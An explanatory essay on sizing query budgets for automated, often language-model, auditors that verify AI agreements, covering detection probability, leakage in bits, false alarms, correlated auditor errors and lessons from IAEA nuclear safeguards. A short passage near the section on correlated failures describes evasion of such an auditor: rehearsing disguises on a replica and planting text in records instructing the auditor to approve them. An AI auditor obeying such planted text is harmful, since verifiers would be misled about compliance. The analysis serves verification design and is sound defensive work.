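# Setting query budgets for verification: detection probability against secret leakage

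## What a query budget limits, and why it is hard to set

A query budget is the agreed maximum number of questions that one party to an agreement may put to an automated auditor about another party's secret records. It is used in verification, which means checking whether states or companies keep the rules they have accepted. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) explain in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that artificial intelligence (AI) may need such checks because states may be unwilling to limit their own AI development if they cannot trust others to do the same, since acting alone could put them at a strategic disadvantage. Rivalry also makes states reluctant to open their data centres and files to one another. An automated auditor can avoid this problem by reading the files on site and giving the other side only short answers. Each answer improves the odds of catching a violation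 but may also reveal a little of what the files contain.

### Who holds the secrets and who sees them

The inspected party is the state or developer that holds the secrets and whose records are under examination. The verifier is the party that wants evidence of compliance. The auditor is an automated system, often a language model, that reads the inspected party's secrets and answers the verifier. A query is one question or check that the verifier puts to the auditor, and a verdict is the auditor's answer, drawn from a short fixed list such as true, false, unsure or error. In treaties, the verifier is the "inspecting party". Game theorists call the verifier the "inspector" and the inspected party the "inspectee", and computer scientists call the inspected party the "prover".

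*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes one way to build such an arrangement. Devices on a data centre's network cables capture evidence of the jobs that run there. The inspected party keeps the readable records, and the verifier receives only a hash of each one, a short string computed from the record that does not reveal its contents but would stop matching if anyone changed them. Later, the verifier picks records at random, and the inspected party must feed them into a sealed evaluation environment, which examines them and releases a result in a format both sides agreed on beforehand. Because the verifier already has the hashes, the inspected party cannot swap an incriminating record for a harmless one after learning which ones the verifier picked.

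A machine is attractive in this role because its memory can be erased. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) contrasts it with a human inspector, who may remember anything in view during a visit to a weapons site. Both sides can read every byte of a computer program and confirm that it transmits only what the job requires. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic have run a demonstration in which participants inspected code together and then ran it on private data from more than one organisation. The assurance is weaker when the auditor is a language model. Both sides may be able to confirm which model ran and that it output only a verdict, but nobody can prove from its billions of numerical parameters that it will judge every record correctly.

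The budget counts answers that leave the sealed environment, not records that the auditor reads inside it. Cankaya expects an automated system to screen millions of jobs a day. Even a budget as small as the 40 questions in Agentic Witnessing, a research design for an auditor of this type, would allow that if the screening results stay inside or come out as a handful of verdicts. A budget does not stop secrets from escaping by another route, such as a tampered chip or a hidden transmitter, so it is worth negotiating only if the environment around the auditor is secure. Harack considers confidential computing, which uses hardware features to shield data while a chip processes it, probably good enough for commercial models, but would not rely on current versions to withstand a determined attempt by the United States or China.

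### What the auditor looks for, and what it must not give away

The rules are mostly hypothetical. Cankaya imagines an agreement that requires developers to report their models during and after training, lets them run only models on an approved list, even internally, and bans listed uses such as fraud or covert influence campaigns. A developer could violate it by training a model without declaring it, running an unapproved model, or using an approved model for a banned purpose. Cankaya thinks the last of these would be the hardest to catch, which makes sense because nothing about the model itself would look wrong.

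Querying records cannot detect every violation. Baker and colleagues, who consider only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, divide verification into confirming that declared computing was what the party said it was and confirming that no undeclared computing took place. Queries about records suit the first task. They can also reveal a gap in the accounts of a known data centre, if the records cover everything that ran there. A verifier cannot query the records of a data centre it does not know about, and Baker and colleagues look to whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence to help detect such sites.

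The secrets include the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training, which would let a thief run a copy), its code and training data, its developer's training methods, and customers' data. Harack writes that companies fear competitors will learn the insights behind their advantage, and that states fear other states will find weaknesses in their industrial or military systems. Cankaya's threat model assumes that the inspected party may be a government and all its domestic companies, conspiring to cheat, and that the verifier may be another such alliance whose real purpose is theft.

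### The tension, and the terms for measuring it

A query budget must be large enough that a violator cannot expect to get away with cheating, but small enough that the verifier cannot use the answers to piece together the secrets the arrangement was meant to protect. Arms control scholars call the same problem the trade-off between transparency and security.

Detection probability is the chance that at least one check exposes a violation, given that a violation of a stated size took place. A cheater therefore has to escape every check to stay hidden. Cankaya takes a rule from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell for when this is enough to deter cheating: the probability of detection, multiplied by the loss from getting caught, must exceed the expected gain. If the loss would be ten times the gain, any detection probability above 10 percent is enough. If it would be only twice the gain, the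 verifier needs more than 50 percent. The verifier rarely knows this ratio, and it may be even lower for a government that expects a decisive military advantage from a secret model.

Leakage is what the verifier learns about the inspected party's secrets beyond whether it complied. Suppose the agreement requires every job to use an approved model. The verifier is entitled to know whether a given job did so. If it also asked whether the job trained a model on text written by another model, the answer would reveal something about the developer's methods. That would be leakage, even if the question sounded relevant to compliance.

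Leakage, where it can be measured, is measured in bits. One bit is the information gained from a yes-or-no answer when both answers were equally likely. A verdict from a list of four carries at most two bits, since two yes-or-no questions can identify one item in four. An answer carries less when the verifier could largely predict it. If the verifier was already 99 percent sure of a "yes", the answer carries about 0.08 bits on average. Bits measure the amount of information and not its value, which is one reason the inspected party may distrust them. A thief would need nearly all of the trillions of bits in a large model's weights, but one bit may be enough to reveal that a rival has abandoned a line of research.

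The leakage cap is the most leakage that the inspected party will accept over a stated period. Only the inspected party knows what its secrets are worth, and it has good reason to exaggerate their value in negotiations, just as the verifier has reason to exaggerate the danger of cheating. Treaties have usually relied on a cruder limit, a quota on the number of inspections. A party's passive quota is the number of inspections it must accept, and its active quota is the number it may carry out.

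A false alarm, a verdict of non-compliance against a party that complied, complicates both detection and secrecy. Cankaya points out that a hash might fail to match because of attempted evasion, a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory, or software that misjudged an unusual case. The agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats each mismatch as cheating, but deterrence weakens if the inspected party can always blame a malfunction. Even a low error rate matters, since a system that screens a million jobs a day and errs once in 10,000 would produce a hundred false alarms daily. Cankaya wants the parties to agree beforehand on a series of increasingly deep disclosures that ends in a finding of either technical error or malice. Each step reveals more, so a budget with no queries reserved for follow-up would leave the verifier with alarms it cannot resolve.

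### A developer with 10,000 job records

Suppose a developer's data centres produce 10,000 job records per quarter, each describing the model, code, data, chips and time used for one piece of work. The verifier holds a hash of every record but cannot read the records themselves. If the developer breaks the agreement, say by training an undeclared model in small pieces, the violation involves 100 of the records. The developer knows which 100, but the verifier cannot distinguish them from the rest.

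In the simplest version of the inspection, the verifier picks a record at random, and the auditor reads it and returns a verdict on whether that job complied. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 record in 100 shows a violation. Ten thousand queries would be certain to find it if the auditor made no mistakes, but they would also give a verifier who wanted to spy ten thousand chances to ask a question whose answer describes the developer's methods. A single query would reveal almost nothing, but it would miss the violation 99 times out of 100. A real violation might affect far more or far fewer of the records, but a budget has to lie somewhere between those extremes.

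### What limits outside assessors in late 2026

It is unclear whether any agreement in force sets a query budget. The proposals above concern agreements that states might sign. In the closest existing arrangements, AI companies voluntarily admit outside assessors, and the terms that participants have described limit scope, redaction and publication rather than queries.

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving what it calls employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company relies on assessors instead of full public disclosure because some of the relevant information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. The six METR employees work on company equipment with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk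 assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls within them.

For a review published in November, METR worked under a broader redaction right, which let Anthropic remove any non-public information from the text. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) explains that, in return, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had used that right and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. These terms did not prevent METR from disagreeing with Anthropic. METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early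 warning threshold.

OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its assessors. The terms vary by assessor. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access to a few models and selected internal evaluations. Transluce may request more access, which OpenAI can refuse, and will report both its requests and the refusals. OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete report. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working at OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access". Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally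 attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently, according to a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

Critics have focused on the depth of this access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. These restrictions differ from a query budget. METR's assignment at OpenAI, as Mowshowitz quotes it, covers the company's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards), and METR may set its own priorities and repeat its searches within that run. The terms as described confine METR to that run but set no limit on the number of queries it may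 make there.

These assessors also see secrets directly, which a rival government's verifier would not. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff members who come on site, and both companies can control what is later made public. These controls work only if the inspected party trusts the assessors. Otherwise, redaction before publication comes too late, and the control has to apply to the answers the verifier receives.

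Numbers appear in this practice, but they don't limit how much assessors may learn. For an earlier assessment of Anthropic, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on responses to more than two dozen questions about the company's February 2026 risk report. That number counts only the questions, and the company's responses were not verdicts from a fixed list, so each could carry far more than two bits. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one developer reported something closer to a budget. It gave outside evaluators higher quotas than ordinary customers but still capped their use, for example by requests per minute or by tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) per day. Those caps apply to use of the model under test. An auditor's verdicts on secret records would need a separate limit on their total over the whole period,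 since a verifier can wait out a limit per minute.

A query budget also assumes that the questions have definite answers. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because AI companies do not yet make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. This objection is strongest for questions such as whether a model would try to escape human control, where an auditor might return "unsure" however many times the verifier asked. A machine can much more easily check whether a given job ran an approved model, and for questions like this, setting the number of queries becomes a statistical problem.

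## How the chance of detection grows with the number of checks

Suppose each query tests one record. Let N be the number of records, d the number that belong to the violation, and n the number the verifier checks. Assume for now that the verifier chooses records uniformly at random and never errs, and that all the violation's records are among the N. The violation then escapes detection only if none of the n checked records belongs to it.

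### The exact formula and two shortcuts

In the running example, N is 10,000 and d is 100. The first pick lands on a good record with probability 9,900/10,000. If it does, 9,899 good records remain among 9,999, so the second pick misses the violation with probability 9,899/9,999, and so on. Multiplying n of these fractions gives the chance of escape, and the detection probability is the rest:

P = 1 − (N − d)/N × (N − d − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − d − n + 1)/(N − n + 1)

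Statisticians call this the hypergeometric form. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) uses it for audits of datasets that outsiders cannot see.

While the sample is small compared with N, the fractions barely change. Treating each of them as 1 − p, where p = d/N is the share of bad records, gives a simpler version:

P ≈ 1 − (1 − p)^n

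This would be exact if the verifier put each record back before picking again. It slightly understates the true figure because a real verifier never checks the same record twice.

Negotiators usually need the reverse calculation, from a target to a number of checks. Call the accepted chance of missing the violation β. Any one bad record stays out of the sample with probability 1 − n/N, so all d of them stay out with probability of roughly (1 − n/N)^d. Setting that equal to β and solving for n gives:

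n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d))

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, uses this rule and rounds the result up. *Investigation of Revised Sampling Method for on-site National Safeguards Inspection* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reports that IAEA inspectors have used the approximation since the early 1990s because they could compute it on a hand-held calculator. Lee and colleagues object that it leads to larger samples than necessary, but *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* (Krieger and Burr) found that the exact formula saves at most three samples in any case relevant to safeguards. For the developer with 10,000 records and a 95 percent target, the rule gives 296 checks and the exact formula gives 294.

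| Detection probability | Checks needed (approx.) | Extra checks since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23 | 23 |
| 50% | 69 | 46 |
| 90% | 228 | 159 |
| 95% | 295 | 67 |
| 99% | 448 | 153 |

Each check adds less to the detection probability than the one before, because it matters only if every earlier check missed. The first check adds one percentage point, the 69th about half a point, and the 295th about a twentieth of a point. Roughly every 69 checks halve the chance of escape, so raising the detection probability from 90 to 99 percent almost doubles the number of checks needed.

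### Why the share of bad records matters more than their total

If 1 percent of the records are bad, 95 percent detection takes 258 checks in an archive of 1,000 records, 294 in one of 10,000, 298 in one of 100,000 and 299 in one of a million. Cankaya makes the same point about data centres: the sample needed for a given level of confidence does not grow with the amount of computing under watch. The draft includes this table:

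| Checks | Bad share that a clean sample rules out (95% confidence) | Chance of detecting a 1% bad share | Chance of detecting a 0.1% bad share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | above 2.95% | 63.4% | 9.52% |
| 300 | above 0.99% | 95.1% | 25.93% |
| 1,000 | above 0.30% | 99.996% | 63.23% |
| 3,000 | above 0.10% | about 100% | 95.03% |
| 10,000 | above 0.030% | about 100% | 99.995% |

The second column is close to 3 divided by the number of checks. "Rules out" means that if more than 0.99 percent of the records were bad, 300 clean checks in a row would happen less than 5 percent of the time. It does not mean there is a 95 percent chance that the developer complied, because that chance also depends on how likely the developer was to cheat in the first place.

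Cankaya concludes that verification becomes statistically useful at hundreds to thousands of checks per audit period. By that standard the 40 questions in Agentic Witnessing are few. If each tested one record, they would catch the running example's violation 33 percent of the time, and 40 clean verdicts would rule out only a bad share above about 7 percent. (A verdict that covers many records at once changes this arithmetic.)

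A sample can be informative even when it is a tiny fraction of the whole. Cankaya gives an example using zero-knowledge proofs, cryptographic methods that prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. At the speed researchers have measured for a 13-billion-parameter model, 100 chips in a fleet of 200,000 could prove about 11,000 requests a day. That is only one request in 1.6 million, but a day without a failed proof would rule out a share of non-compliant requests above 0.028 percent.

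However, the developer can lower the share of bad records by padding the archive. If it adds 90,000 trivial jobs, the same 100 bad records make up only 0.1 percent of the total, and 95 percent detection takes about 2,950 checks instead of 295. In *Statistical Sampling Plans for Prior Measurement Verification*, a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Piepel and Brouns (1982) describe a possible remedy, giving larger containers a proportionally larger chance of selection. A verifier could weight jobs by chip time in the same way, so that adding tiny jobs would do little to reduce the chance of selecting a bad record.

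No weighting of the checks helps much if the violation fits into one ordinary-looking record. Checking 295 of 10,000 records would find it about 3 percent of the time. Karamuk and colleagues give a similar example, in which opening a tenth of the items exposes at least one of 50 bad ones more than 99 percent of the time, but a single bad one only 10 percent of the time.

Any detection probability is calculated for a violation of a particular size, and planners may guess that size wrong. *Serological Patterns of Brucellosis, Leptospirosis and Q Fever in Bos indicus Cattle* reports on a survey in Cameroon whose sampling plan was meant for foot-and-mouth disease. The plan was designed to identify 95 percent of infected herds, on the assumption that half the animals in such a herd would carry the infection. Brucellosis turned out to be much rarer within herds. With ten animals tested and 15 percent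 of the herd infected, the estimated chance of identifying the herd was 84 percent.

### When the auditor misses a bad record

The assumptions so far are convenient but mostly false. Vets who want to show that a region is free of a disease similarly assume that the test is perfect and that every animal is equally likely to be infected and to be tested. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* notes that these assumptions usually do not hold.

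The formula assumes that the auditor flags every bad record it reads. If it instead flags each one with probability s, its sensitivity, and its misses are independent, p × s replaces p in the formula. With a sensitivity of 80 percent, 295 checks detect the violation about 91 percent of the time instead of 95, and the verifier needs roughly 370 checks to get back to 95. With a sensitivity of 50 percent, detection falls to about 77 percent and the requirement rises to about 590. The chance of detection still approaches certainty as the number of checks grows, so a larger budget can make up for a mediocre auditor.

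A single check is mediocre at detecting violations, and how mediocre depends on the question. Judging whether outputs show a banned use is harder than checking a model against an approved list, so with the same query budget for both questions, detection would be much weaker for banned uses than for unapproved models.

Sensitivity also depends on what the violator does. In *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards*, Bevill, Krieger and colleagues separate the chance of selecting a tampered item from the chance of identifying it when an inspector measures it. If a thief empties a few containers, inspectors will rarely sample one of them, but the loss will be obvious when they do. If the thief takes a little from many containers, inspectors will often sample one, but the loss may be too small for the instrument to detect. The IAEA calculates the detection probability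 for many such plans and reports the lowest.

The thief can also take material from more than one category of item. In an invented but realistic enrichment plant, Bevill and colleagues found that the thief's best plan was to take about a fifth of the target amount from cylinders of depleted uranium and the rest from enriched ones. Inspectors would have detected this theft only 11.2 percent of the time. The calculation assumes that the thief takes equal amounts from each tampered item within a category. *Evaluating Safeguards Statistical Assumptions via Stochastic Simulation* tested that assumption and found significant complexity in how well measurements of partial losses work.

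An AI developer has a similar choice. It could split the undeclared training into 1,000 pieces rather than 100, which would raise p from 1 to 10 percent if the archive stayed the same size. Splitting helps the developer only if it makes each piece look so ordinary that sensitivity falls by more than a factor of ten. Nobody can say in general whether it would, so the verifier should estimate sensitivity from the most evasive violations a test team can devise rather than from typical ones.

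### False alarms and the cheater who hides among them

A larger sample gives the auditor more chances to flag a compliant developer by mistake. If each check on a good record produces a false alarm with probability f, the chance of at least one in n checks is 1 − (1 − f)^n, which has the same shape as the detection curve. The same problem arises in the Cameroon study, where testing more animals lowers the chance that a healthy herd passes.

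Piepel and Brouns nevertheless favour treating a single defect as a finding, since investigators can usually resolve a mistaken one and continue. Without such follow-up, the verifier must require several flags before it alleges a violation, which lowers the chance of detection. The next table applies this stricter rule to the running example with 295 checks, using the smallest number of flags that keeps the risk of a wrongful finding below 5 percent.

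| False-alarm rate per check | Chance that a compliant developer gets at least one flag | Flags needed for a finding | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 3% | 1 | 95% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2 | 84% |
| 1% | 95% | 7 | 37% |

In the last row, a compliant developer expects about three flags and the violator about six, a difference too small to tell them apart by counting flags.

Commenters on an online version of Cankaya's draft objected that catching one instance of cheating through random sampling is enough only if a flag means cheating. They said a violator could succeed without evading the samples, by keeping its violations about as frequent as the auditor's ordinary errors and waiting for the verifier to get used to dismissing flags.

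Cankaya's answer is the escalation procedure that both sides agree on in advance, and early tests that show them the system's typical false alarms. This works if follow-up can separate error from malice. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, a compliant developer would face about three deeper disclosures a quarter, and detection would return to 95 percent. But if the follow-up relies on the same uncertain judgement as the original flag, escalation adds disclosures without adding evidence. The commenters seem right that the auditor's error rate limits what any procedure can establish, and the parties would need to measure that rate before setting a budget.

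### Checks that fail together

The formula with p × s treats each miss as a separate piece of bad luck. Misses may instead have a common cause. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the auditor has a blind spot for the particular method the developer used, and that it is otherwise perfect. Call that chance q. Then:

P ≈ (1 − q) × [1 − (1 − p)^n]

With 295 checks, the auditor with the blind spot has a detection probability of about 76 percent, compared with 91 percent for an auditor that misses a random fifth of bad records. With 1,000 checks, the auditor with random misses exceeds 99.9 percent, while the one with the blind spot levels off at 80 percent. More checks cannot raise its detection probability above 1 − q.

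Checks can also fail together when they are done in batches. Piepel and Brouns consider a storeroom of 100 containers, ten of which a thief has emptied. Inspectors who pick twenty containers individually at random have a 90 percent chance of finding an empty container. But if the containers stand on ten shelves of ten and the thief emptied a single shelf, inspectors who save time by checking two whole shelves have only a 20 percent chance of finding it.

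Epidemiologists correct for this with the design effect, which *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* (Stevenson, 2021) gives as 1 + (b − 1)ρ, where b is the number of animals tested per herd and ρ measures how alike animals in the same herd are. With 10 checks per shelf and shelves that are either full or empty, ρ is 1 and the design effect is 10, so 20 checks are only as informative as two independent checks. The same problem could arise in the simplest version of Cankaya's design, where hashes do not line up with whole files and the verifier has to request long runs of consecutive hashes, because neighbouring records probably come from the same job.

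A second auditor built on a different model is an obvious remedy for a blind spot. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how independent different models are by having them judge which of two answers was better and comparing the verdicts with trusted labels. Three leading models from different companies were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Dividing the number of judges by the design effect gives 3/(1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4 independent judges.

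If that correlation held for the blind spot above, two auditors who each have a 20 percent chance of missing the method would both miss it 13 percent of the time, rather than the 4 percent expected if they were independent. Adding the second auditor would raise the ceiling on detection from 80 to 87 percent, rather than to 96. The figure is only suggestive, since choosing the better of two answers is a different task from checking compliance.

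Other studies also find shared errors but differ on which models share them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantially higher correlation between models from the same developer, whereas Hossain and colleagues found it about as high across companies as within one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different type of automated judge. Adding five smaller, weaker models to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but the majority vote of the three leading models alone was still more accurate than that of the mixed group.

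An opponent makes all of this worse because it can deliberately influence q. Cankaya notes that an attacker can rehearse in secret on a replica of the verification system, and a developer with a copy of the auditor could try disguises until one worked. It could also plant text in its records instructing the auditor to approve them. One countermeasure is to keep the hashes and records and screen them again later with newer software, so that a disguise must also work against future auditors, though these later checks would need a budget too.

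### Violations outside the sampled records

The formula covers only the records in the pool. If the developer keeps 90 of its 100 bad records out of the archive, 295 checks have about a 26 percent chance of catching at least one of the other ten. If it keeps out all 100, the detection probability is zero even when the verifier checks every record in the archive. Karamuk and colleagues state explicitly that sampling shows the quality of the items in the pool, not that the pool is complete, and note that election auditors leave completeness to a separate audit.

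Two related loopholes are easier to close. A developer might refuse to produce a record the verifier picked, so the agreement should count a missing record as a failed check. The developer might also prepare several versions of the archive, see which records the draw selects from each, and present only a version whose sample contains no bad records. In an example from Karamuk and colleagues, with ten bad items among 1,000 and a sample of 100, five hidden attempts raise the chance of escaping detection from 35 to 88 percent. To prevent this, their protocol has the data holder register one set of hashes under an agreed name before a public source of random numbers determines the sample.

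Checking whether the records are complete requires a different kind of evidence. Cankaya proposes comparing the recorded work with what the data centre's chips and memory could have done in the same time. A large unexplained gap would suggest that jobs are missing from the records.

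## How nuclear safeguards set detection goals and limit access

A detection probability means little until the parties agree on how large a violation the checks must catch. The running example assumed a size of 100 records out of 10,000, but nuclear inspectors have had to choose a size and defend it. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons must let the IAEA check all their peaceful nuclear material. INFCIRC/153, the model text for these inspection agreements, gives the aim as the "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" of this material, and deterrence "by the risk of early detection". It does not give a number for any of these phrases.

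### Four numbers for "timely detection"

A panel of technical experts, the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation (SAGSI), was responsible for finding numbers. It considered the problem for several years, according to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005). In 1977 it proposed values for the significant quantity, the detection time, the detection probability and the false-alarm probability. SAGSI offered these values as provisional guidelines, not requirements, and the IAEA accepted them as such.

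A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material that might be enough for a state to make one nuclear explosive. The *IAEA Safeguards Glossary* lists the current values (IAEA, 2022). Enrichment raises the share of U-235, the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to turn it into weapon parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds, 1–3 months from used reactor fuel |
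| Highly enriched uranium (20% U-235 or more) | 25 kg of U-235 | the same |
| Uranium with less than 20% U-235 | 75 kg of U-235 | 3–12 months |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes | 3–12 months |

The agency explained where the numbers came from in a booklet for general readers, *IAEA Safeguards* (IAEA (1983)). The amounts for plutonium and highly enriched uranium match estimates that the booklet traces to a 1967 United Nations document. They include material unavoidably lost in manufacturing, so they exceed the minimum needed for a chain reaction. The agency acknowledged that states with advanced weapons programmes could manage with less.

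The last column gives conversion times, which assume that the cheater has already built the necessary plants, rehearsed the process and tested every non-nuclear part of the bomb. On SAGSI's advice, the IAEA set its detection times at the same order of magnitude, which it took to mean within a factor of three. If detection took much longer, other governments would get the alarm after the weapon was ready.

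The IAEA aimed to detect a diversion 90 to 95 percent of the time and to keep false alarms below 5 percent. According to the booklet, such values "cannot be deduced from physical or technical axioms", and policy has to play a part in choosing them. The agency could not know how a state considering diversion would judge the risk, or what penalties other states would impose. It also could not calculate the overall detection probability at a typical plant, because nobody had a satisfactory way to add the contribution of cameras and seals to the statistics for material measurements.

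The 5 percent figure served only to calculate sample sizes. The actual rate of false accusations was far lower, because inspectors followed up each anomaly before drawing a conclusion. They found many anomalies every year, mostly printing errors, measurement errors and instrument failures, and resolved all of them. That record supports Cankaya's case for agreeing on follow-up steps in advance, at least where a second measurement can resolve the anomaly.

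Sampling plans today often aim for a detection probability below 90 percent. The IAEA's glossary lists three common levels: high (90 percent), medium (50 percent) and low (20 percent). It gives 1 percent as a typical false-alarm probability. By the rule that Cankaya borrows for deterrence, a 20 percent chance of detection is enough only if a violator that is caught would lose more than five times what it hoped to gain. But if the falsified containers stay in the store and inspectors draw a fresh sample each quarter, four inspections at the low level have a 59 percent chance of finding at least one.

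### From 75 kilograms to a number of cylinders

Bevill and colleagues describe a hypothetical enrichment plant that shows how inspectors can turn a detection goal into a work plan. One of its stores holds 500 cylinders of enriched uranium, each containing 60 kg of U-235. The significant quantity is 75 kg, so a thief would need to take material from at least two cylinders. For two altered cylinders among 500, the IAEA's sample-size rule requires 342 measurements at the high detection level, 147 at the medium level and 53 at the low level.

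These figures assume that an inspector who measures a falsified cylinder always detects the falsification. Real instruments have measurement error, and the IAEA flags a cylinder only if the reading differs from the declared amount by more than three standard deviations of that error. The plan for this store calls for 25 measurements with a quick method whose error is 15 percent, 12 with a method whose error is 2 percent, and 7 with one whose error is 0.1 percent. The quick method has an even chance of raising a flag when 45 percent of the contents are missing, while the most precise method has the same chance when only 0.3 percent is missing.

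Suppose the thief takes 37.5 kg from each of two cylinders. Any of the methods would almost certainly reveal the loss in a cylinder it measured, but the 44 measurements have only a 17 percent chance of including either one. If the thief takes 25 kg from each of three, the quick method misses about two-thirds of the affected cylinders it measures, and the chance of detection falls slightly, to about 16 percent. Spreading the theft further, with 3 kg taken from each of 25 cylinders, raises the chance above 40 percent, because the better instruments are much more likely to measure an affected cylinder.

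The worst-case detection probability for this store is therefore about 16 percent, below even the low level. But a plant's protection does not rest on a single sample, and the thief would still have to enrich the uranium further without being discovered.

The calculation depends on an error model that may not match the instrument. *Evaluating Safeguards Statistical Assumptions via Stochastic Simulation* examined both this model and the equal-theft assumption. The researchers simulated diversions of up to two significant quantities, using typical inspection data, and first confirmed that the simulation reproduced the IAEA's standard models. They then replaced the usual bell curve for instrument errors with other shapes. For one detector, the HM-5, they measured reactor fuel elements while removing plates one at a time and fitted curves to the results. They thought that insights from comparing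 these curves with the standard model could improve inspections. The same method would suit an automated auditor. Testers could plant violations in a set of records, make them gradually fainter, and record the point at which the auditor stops detecting them.

### A cap on inspectors' time

INFCIRC/153 also protects the inspected state by limiting inspections. It requires the IAEA to keep the number, intensity, duration and timing of routine inspections to the minimum consistent with effective safeguards, and it restricts inspectors to agreed "strategic points" within a plant. It also sets a maximum routine inspection effort for each facility. This maximum is mostly measured in person-days, each of which allows one inspector up to eight hours of access on one day, whereas other treaties often limit the number of inspections.

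| Facility | Maximum routine inspection per year |
|---|---|
| Any with no more than 5 effective kilograms | one inspection |
| Reactors and sealed stores | 50 person-days |
| Plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5% | 30 × √L person-days, or 450 if that is higher |
| All others | 100 + 0.4 × L person-days |

L is the largest of the plant's inventory, annual throughput and maximum potential annual production, measured in effective kilograms. This unit gives more weight to material closer to weapons use. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram, while a kilogram of uranium enriched to 4 percent counts as 0.0016.

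The square-root formula allows less inspection per kilogram at larger plants. A plutonium plant with 400 effective kilograms must accept up to 600 person-days of inspection a year, and one with 1,600 must accept up to 1,200. But the significant quantity stays at 8 kg however big the plant is, so if the containers are the same size, four times as many containers require four times as many measurements. The parties to an AI agreement would face the same problem if they fixed the size of the violation and let the query budget grow more slowly than the archive.

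If the information available to the IAEA is inadequate, it may carry out special inspections beyond the routine maximum, subject to consultation with the state. For many years, money limited the agency's inspections more than law did. The IAEA and the state agree on a planned inspection effort for each facility. According to the IAEA's 1983 booklet, the agency carried out only 39 percent of the planned total in 1979 and about 54 percent in 1981. It still largely met its quantity goals at most of the sensitive plants, partly by inspecting less sensitive ones less often.

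A limit on time is also a crude protection for secrets, because a day spent weighing cylinders counts the same as a day spent beside equipment that a rival would like to copy. This was tolerable at most facilities but not at centrifuge plants.

### Unannounced visits to centrifuge halls

A gas centrifuge plant enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas in long chains of centrifuges called cascades. A plant that makes reactor fuel could also make weapons material if its operator reconnected the cascades or fed the product through them again, so inspectors want to see the centrifuge halls. The operator wants to keep inspectors out because the centrifuge design is commercially valuable and could help another state build its own centrifuges.

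This dispute delayed a model inspection scheme for more than a decade, as Walker (2017) recounts from government archives in *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project*. In November 1980 six countries interested in the technology (the United Kingdom, West Germany, the Netherlands, the United States, Japan and Australia) began negotiations with the IAEA and Euratom, the European inspectorate. Even the United Kingdom, West Germany and the Netherlands, which ran a joint enrichment business, struggled to agree with each other. By late 1981 the British and West German governments feared that the Dutch would agree to their own inspection terms for the plant at Almelo.

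The project settled in early 1983 on "limited-frequency unannounced access". Menzel, who edited the project's report, *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants*, presents this as the best way to make inspections credible while protecting sensitive information and placing little burden on the operator. The approach applies to plants that declare enrichment of 5 percent or less. Inspectors do most of their work outside the halls, where they check the uranium that enters and leaves the plant. Marvin Miller, a safeguards specialist quoted by Cochran, describes monthly visits that normally last several days. Inspectors may demand entry to the halls at short notice between these visits.

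The scheme has no universal number of visits. According to the IAEA's glossary, both the frequency of access and the activities in the hall depend on the plant's design and operation. The Belfer Center's *The Past, Present, and Future Development of International Safeguards*, a summary of a seminar that Walker gave on the archival research, reports that the negotiators settled the question of access to the halls largely through political compromise. This is unsurprising, because the information an inspector gains from glimpsing a centrifuge has no obvious measure in bits, and the two sides had no common unit for weighing it against detection.

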